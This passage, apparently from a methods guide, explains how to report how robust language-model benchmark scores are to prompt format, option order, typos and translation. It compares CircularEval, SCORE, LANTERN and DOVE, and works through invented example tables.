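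*PEARL* (2026), a video benchmark, instead adds "None" entries to questions with fewer than four options, then places the correct answer once in each of the four positions. Every question therefore gets four passes, but some questions are still easier to guess than others. A model that ignores the "None" entries and guesses between two real options gets all four passes right 6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it guesses among four real options.

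*Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) scores the same models in three ways. The first uses the original order of the answer options, the second counts each rotation of the options as a separate question, and the third gives credit only if the model answers every rotation correctly. The models are from August 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

| Accuracy (%) | SITE: original order | SITE: rotations separate | SITE: all rotations | MMSI: original order | MMSI: rotations separate | MMSI: all rotations |
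|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 71.0 | 61.5 | 48.0 | 31.3 | 29.2 | 9.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 75.9 | 69.1 | 58.3 | 33.1 | 32.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5 | 80.1 | 78.3 | 72.4 | 41.9 | 41.4 | 26.1 |

On SITE, GPT-5 scores 9 points higher than GPT-5 nano in the original order and 24 points higher when a model must answer a question correctly in every rotation to get credit. On MMSI, the stricter rule lowers GPT-5 nano's score from 31.3% to 9.8%, which suggests that it guessed many of its right answers in the original order.

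The second method implicitly weights each question by its number of options, so a question with six options counts three times as much as one with two. On a third benchmark, GPT-5's score rose from 86.6% in the original order to 87.9% with separate rotations, which the paper attributes to easier questions having more options. Averaging the rotations of each question before averaging over questions would give every question equal weight.

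CircularEval is still in use. *Learning from Another Angle* (2026) applies it to the English and Chinese versions of MMBench and reports the result as "accuracy". A reader who compares that figure with an ordinary accuracy from another paper would underrate the model.

### Ranges and consistency rates

Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025), in *SCORE*, publish a range instead of a minimum. SCORE comes from NVIDIA and is part of the lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program from the research group EleutherAI that runs benchmarks. It has three tests:

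| Test | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Ten prompts, with and without a request to reason step by step | Question and options |
| Choice order | The position of the correct answer, which is the same for all questions in a run | Prompt and question |
| Random seed | Five runs at temperature 0.7 | The whole input |

For each test, Nalbandyan and colleagues report the mean accuracy with the lowest and highest in brackets, and

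consistency rate = average over items of (pairs of matching answers ÷ all pairs of answers)

The consistency rate ignores the answer key, so two identical wrong answers match. For multiple-choice questions, it is described as comparing option letters. But the choice-order test moves the correct answer to a different letter in every run, so a perfect model would get a rate of zero under that rule. The reported rates are 76%, so the program presumably compares the options themselves on this test.

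The range is more informative than the best score, which developers often advertise. On AGIEval, a collection of questions from human exams, Yi-1.5 34B and Llama-3 70B had similar best scores, 71.1% and 72.4%, but their lowest scores were 60.6% and 68.8%. The measured gap between two models also depended on the order of the answer choices. On MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1 405B led the 70B model by 70.5% to 69.5% with the correct answers in one position and by 75% to 63% with them in another.

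If every correct answer is in the same position within a run, a model that always picks option A scores 100% when that position is A and 0% in every other run. The range can therefore reflect a preference for certain letters as well as sensitivity to order. Nalbandyan and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and use the design partly to detect such preferences. CircularEval counts an item only if the model answers it correctly wherever the correct answer is placed, so a model that always picks A scores zero.

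One of the ten prompts sharply lowered every model's accuracy on both multiple-choice datasets. It told models to reply with only a single letter and also to conclude with a sentence naming the best answer. Nalbandyan and colleagues excluded it from the multiple-choice analysis to avoid exaggerated claims. They print the prompt and disclose the exclusion, which is good practice, but they decided to exclude it after seeing the results. Contradictory instructions occur in real products, so a reader could reasonably want that prompt included.

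The overall range pools all three tests. MMLU-Pro has 24 settings (nine prompts, ten positions and five seeds), while MATH, a set of competition problems without answer options, has only 15. The two ranges are therefore not comparable, just as spreads over different numbers of variants are not.

The seed test is a rough control for the other two. With the same prompt and options each time, Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro varied by 2.3 points, but only 54.4% of its answer pairs matched. A low consistency rate across ten prompts would therefore be weak evidence that wording matters, unless repeated runs of one prompt at the same temperature gave a much higher rate.

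The paper's plots show each model's range of accuracies with the consistency rate marked beside it. NVIDIA's *SCORE Leaderboard* publishes the same two measures.

### One column per variant

Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, avoid a headline number. They print the accuracy under every variant next to a default column. LANTERN covers twelve open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters. Three families of question changes introduce typos, duplicate a letter or remove a letter, each in 10, 30 or 50% of the words. These families have an order, so a curve is legitimate. The results for Phi-3.5-mini on MMLU fall steadily:

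| Accuracy (%) | Unchanged | 10% of words | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 68.65 | 65.89 | 61.99 | 58.05 |
| Letters removed | 68.65 | 66.79 | 63.18 | 59.80 |
| Letters duplicated | 68.65 | 67.34 | 65.74 | 63.59 |

When 50% of words are changed, typos lower the score by 5.5 points more than duplicated letters do, so the share of changed words does not work as a common severity scale even for these closely related changes.

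Four other variants change the answer options and have no order. Three of them replace a wrong option with "None of these", "All of the above" or a phrase like "Both A and B". The fourth replaces the correct option with "None of these", which becomes the right answer. On MMLU, this lowered the accuracy of Phi-4, the strongest model tested, from 76.9% to 33.8%. The model now has to reject every substantive option instead of recognising the right one, which is a different skill. On MUSR, a test of reasoning about stories with few options per question, the same change raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 34.4% to 66.7%. Kodavali and Singh attribute such results to a bias towards "None of these" when there are only two or three options. Separate columns are the right choice because averaging this variant with the typos would produce a number with no clear meaning.

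Separate columns also let readers spot errors that a summary would hide. Gemma-2-2B scored 7.35% on the default version of MMLU-Pro and 22.17% after typos in a tenth of the words, which would be a drop rate of −202%. Kodavali and Singh take this as a sign of robustness. More likely, something went wrong with the default run, because random guessing among ten options would score about 10%. The model scored close to the default in two of the tests with altered options (7.88% and 7.31%), so the runs with altered questions probably used a different set-up.

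The default score can also differ between tables. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GPQA, it is 34.38% in the table of question changes and 31.92% in the table of option changes. This 2.5-point difference is as large as many of the effects in those tables.

Kodavali and Singh repeated the random perturbations with three seeds. For MMLU, the average standard deviations were between 0.5 and 1 point, so the drops in the table above are much larger than the variation between seeds. Their validity check is less convincing. They found no significant difference between the word frequencies of the original and perturbed questions, but word frequencies over a whole dataset can stay almost the same even if many individual questions have become unanswerable.

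### Releasing every answer

Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025), in *DOVE*, treat the score table itself as the main product. They took 100 questions from each of 78 multiple-choice datasets and varied five features of the prompt:

| Feature | Number of values |
|---|---|
| Labels of the options, such as Roman numerals | 6 |
| Separator between options | 7 |
| Order of the options | 6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 13 |
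| Worked examples (none or five) | 2 |

Combining these values in every possible way gives 6 × 7 × 6 × 13 × 2 = 6,552 prompts per question, or about 51 million answers per model. Across five small open-weight models, the total is over 250 million. The release includes the full response, token probabilities, scoring method and score for each answer. Habba and colleagues estimate that repeating this on a commercial cloud service would cost more than 25,000 dollars.

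Every value of one feature appears with every combination of the others, so the effect of a single feature is easy to isolate. Habba and colleagues average the accuracy over all prompts that share a value, such as Roman numerals, and compare the averages. For Mistral-7B, the wording of the instruction alone changed average accuracy by 8 points.

They also compute a *divergence score* for the customary prompt:

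divergence = (accuracy with the customary prompt − average accuracy over all prompts) ÷ standard deviation over prompts

Mistral's divergence was above 1 in 35 of the 57 MMLU subjects. Published scores that use the customary prompt would therefore overstate how well this model performs under a typical prompt from the collection. A developer who favours a particular format could learn much from this number, and reporting it takes only one extra line.

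Some of DOVE's ranges need to be read with caution. OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag ran from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt, but one of the option orders puts the correct answer first in every question, so a model that strongly prefers the first option could score near 99% with that order and near 1% with others. Using many prompts also widens the range by chance. In the coin-tossing model from the discussion of spread, 6,552 prompts on 100 questions would produce an expected spread of about 37 points even if the prompt had no effect. Chance affects the averages over shared values much less.

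Habba and colleagues also plot a histogram of each item's success rate, the share of prompts under which the model answers it correctly. For Models X and Y from the first section, every item would have a success rate of 75%, while Model Z would have three items at 100% and one at 0%. The histogram shows whether a model fails the same questions across prompts. Habba and colleagues suggest calling an item inherently hard for a model if the model gets it wrong under every prompt, though a wrong answer key would produce the same result.

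With all the answers public, other researchers can apply any rule they prefer, including HELM's and SCORE's, without running a model.

### One score table under several rules

The table below uses invented data to show which option a model picked for each of five questions in each of four versions. The model's accuracies on the four versions are 60, 80, 60 and 80%.

| | Correct option | Original | Capitals | Typos | Paraphrase |
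|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | A | A | A | A | A |
| Item 2 | C | C | C | C | C |
| Item 3 | B | B | B | D | B |
| Item 4 | D | A | D | D | D |
| Item 5 | A | C | C | C | C |

| Rule | Headline number |
|---|---|
| Plain average over all four versions | 70% |
| HELM's robustness | 40% |
| ReCode's Robust Pass | 60% |
| ReCode's Robust Drop | 0% |
| SCORE's accuracy | 70% [60%, 80%] |
| SCORE's consistency rate | 80% |

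HELM's rule counts only items 1 and 2. ReCode's Robust Pass also counts item 4, because the model failed only the original version, which this measure leaves out. Robust Pass therefore equals the original accuracy of 60%, and the Robust Drop is zero, even though the model's success on two of the five items depended on the version. ReCode's third measure, Robust Relative, counts both of those items and is 40%.

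The consistency rate is higher than the average accuracy because item 5 gets a perfect consistency score for four identical wrong answers. Items 3 and 4 each have three matching pairs out of six. An article could truthfully describe this model as "40% robust", "80% consistent" or showing no drop. The rule therefore has to appear next to the number, along with whether the original counts as a version.

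### Translated benchmarks

Developers can report results on translated benchmarks as an average over languages, an accuracy for each language, or a percentage of the English score. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives each language's score as a percentage of the English one, which can mislead without the English accuracy, for the reason given in the section on drops. Printing the English accuracy once would be enough, since readers could then calculate the others by multiplication.

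An average accuracy over languages is less useful on its own than the accuracy in the worst language or the accuracy as a percentage of that in English, because readers can't tell from it how the languages were weighted or which was weakest. A table with one accuracy per language takes more room but lets readers compute all three.

A leaderboard can also cover a single language. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) lists translated MMLU alongside other benchmarks, such as AlGhafa and MadinahQA, and gives a mean score over the set. Giving translated MMLU its own column helps readers judge whether a model does well only on the translated test. As with the other HELM leaderboards, all requests and responses are public, so outsiders can trace scoring errors. Stanford CRFM added an erratum in June 2026 about a bug in the first version.

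None of these layouts shows whether a score in a given language depends on the prompt format. To find out, a tester has to run every format in every language, for instance five formats in each of ten languages. The 50 accuracies fit in a small table, and the tester can add each language's average accuracy and worst format. The report should also state whether the instructions were in English or in the language of the questions, since changing the instruction language is also a change of form.

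When evaluators test whether a model refuses harmful requests, they conventionally report the share it refuses in each language or encoding, next to the share for the plain version.

### A worked reporting record

The record below is for an invented model tested on 500 four-option science questions. Its intended reader is a company whose customers use the model through other firms' forms and can't change the prompt format.

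| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Variants | Eight prompt formats, F0 to F7, printed in full in an appendix |
| Generator | F0 is the benchmark's customary format; a program drew F1 to F7 at random from 240 combinations of separator, capitals and option labels |
| Reference version | F0, because published scores use it |
| Validity check | A program confirmed that the words of questions and options were unchanged; two people read 50 answers marked wrong under the lowest-scoring format and confirmed 49 |
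| Variants removed | None |
| Runs | Two per item and format at temperature 1, the setting in the product |
| Item-level results | A public file of 8,000 rows with the prompt, response, extracted option and score |
| Accuracy by format (%) | F0 82.0, F1 81.4, F2 80.2, F3 79.6, F4 78.8, F5 77.4, F6 75.0, F7 69.6 |
| Main summary | Worst format: 69.6% (95% interval for F7: 65.8 to 73.4) |
| Reason | A customer may be stuck with any of these formats |
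| Average over formats | 78.0% (75.1 to 80.9) |
| Drop from F0 to F7 | 12.4 points (paired interval: 9.1 to 15.7) |
| Control | Eight sham variants, all identical to F0, with two runs each: spread of 1.8 points |
| How the intervals were made | Bootstrap over items, with the eight formats held fixed |

Comparing the 12.4-point spread with the control shows that random variation between runs would account for a small part of it. The control doesn't correct for choosing F7 after looking at the results. To correct for that, the tester can split the questions into halves, as described in the section on spread.

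The record includes F0 in the average, which gives the customary format the same weight as each random one. Leaving it out would lower the average to 77.4%. Both choices are defensible, and readers can compute either average because the record lists all eight accuracies.

Readers with other needs can use the same record. A developer who can choose the format would look at F0 and should confirm its 82.0% on fresh questions. A company that knows half its traffic arrives as F0 and half as F6 can expect about 78.5%. Someone who wants HELM's rule can apply it to the item-level file, but must first decide whether an item counts as correct when only one of its two runs succeeded. Requiring both runs to succeed makes the rule stricter and lets random variation lower the score.

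A test with several families of perturbations needs one such record for each family. Records for encodings should also include the share of items decoded, and records for translations should include the translator and the extent of human review. The intervals for small languages will often be wide, so a tester with a limited budget should add questions in those languages before adding prompt formats.
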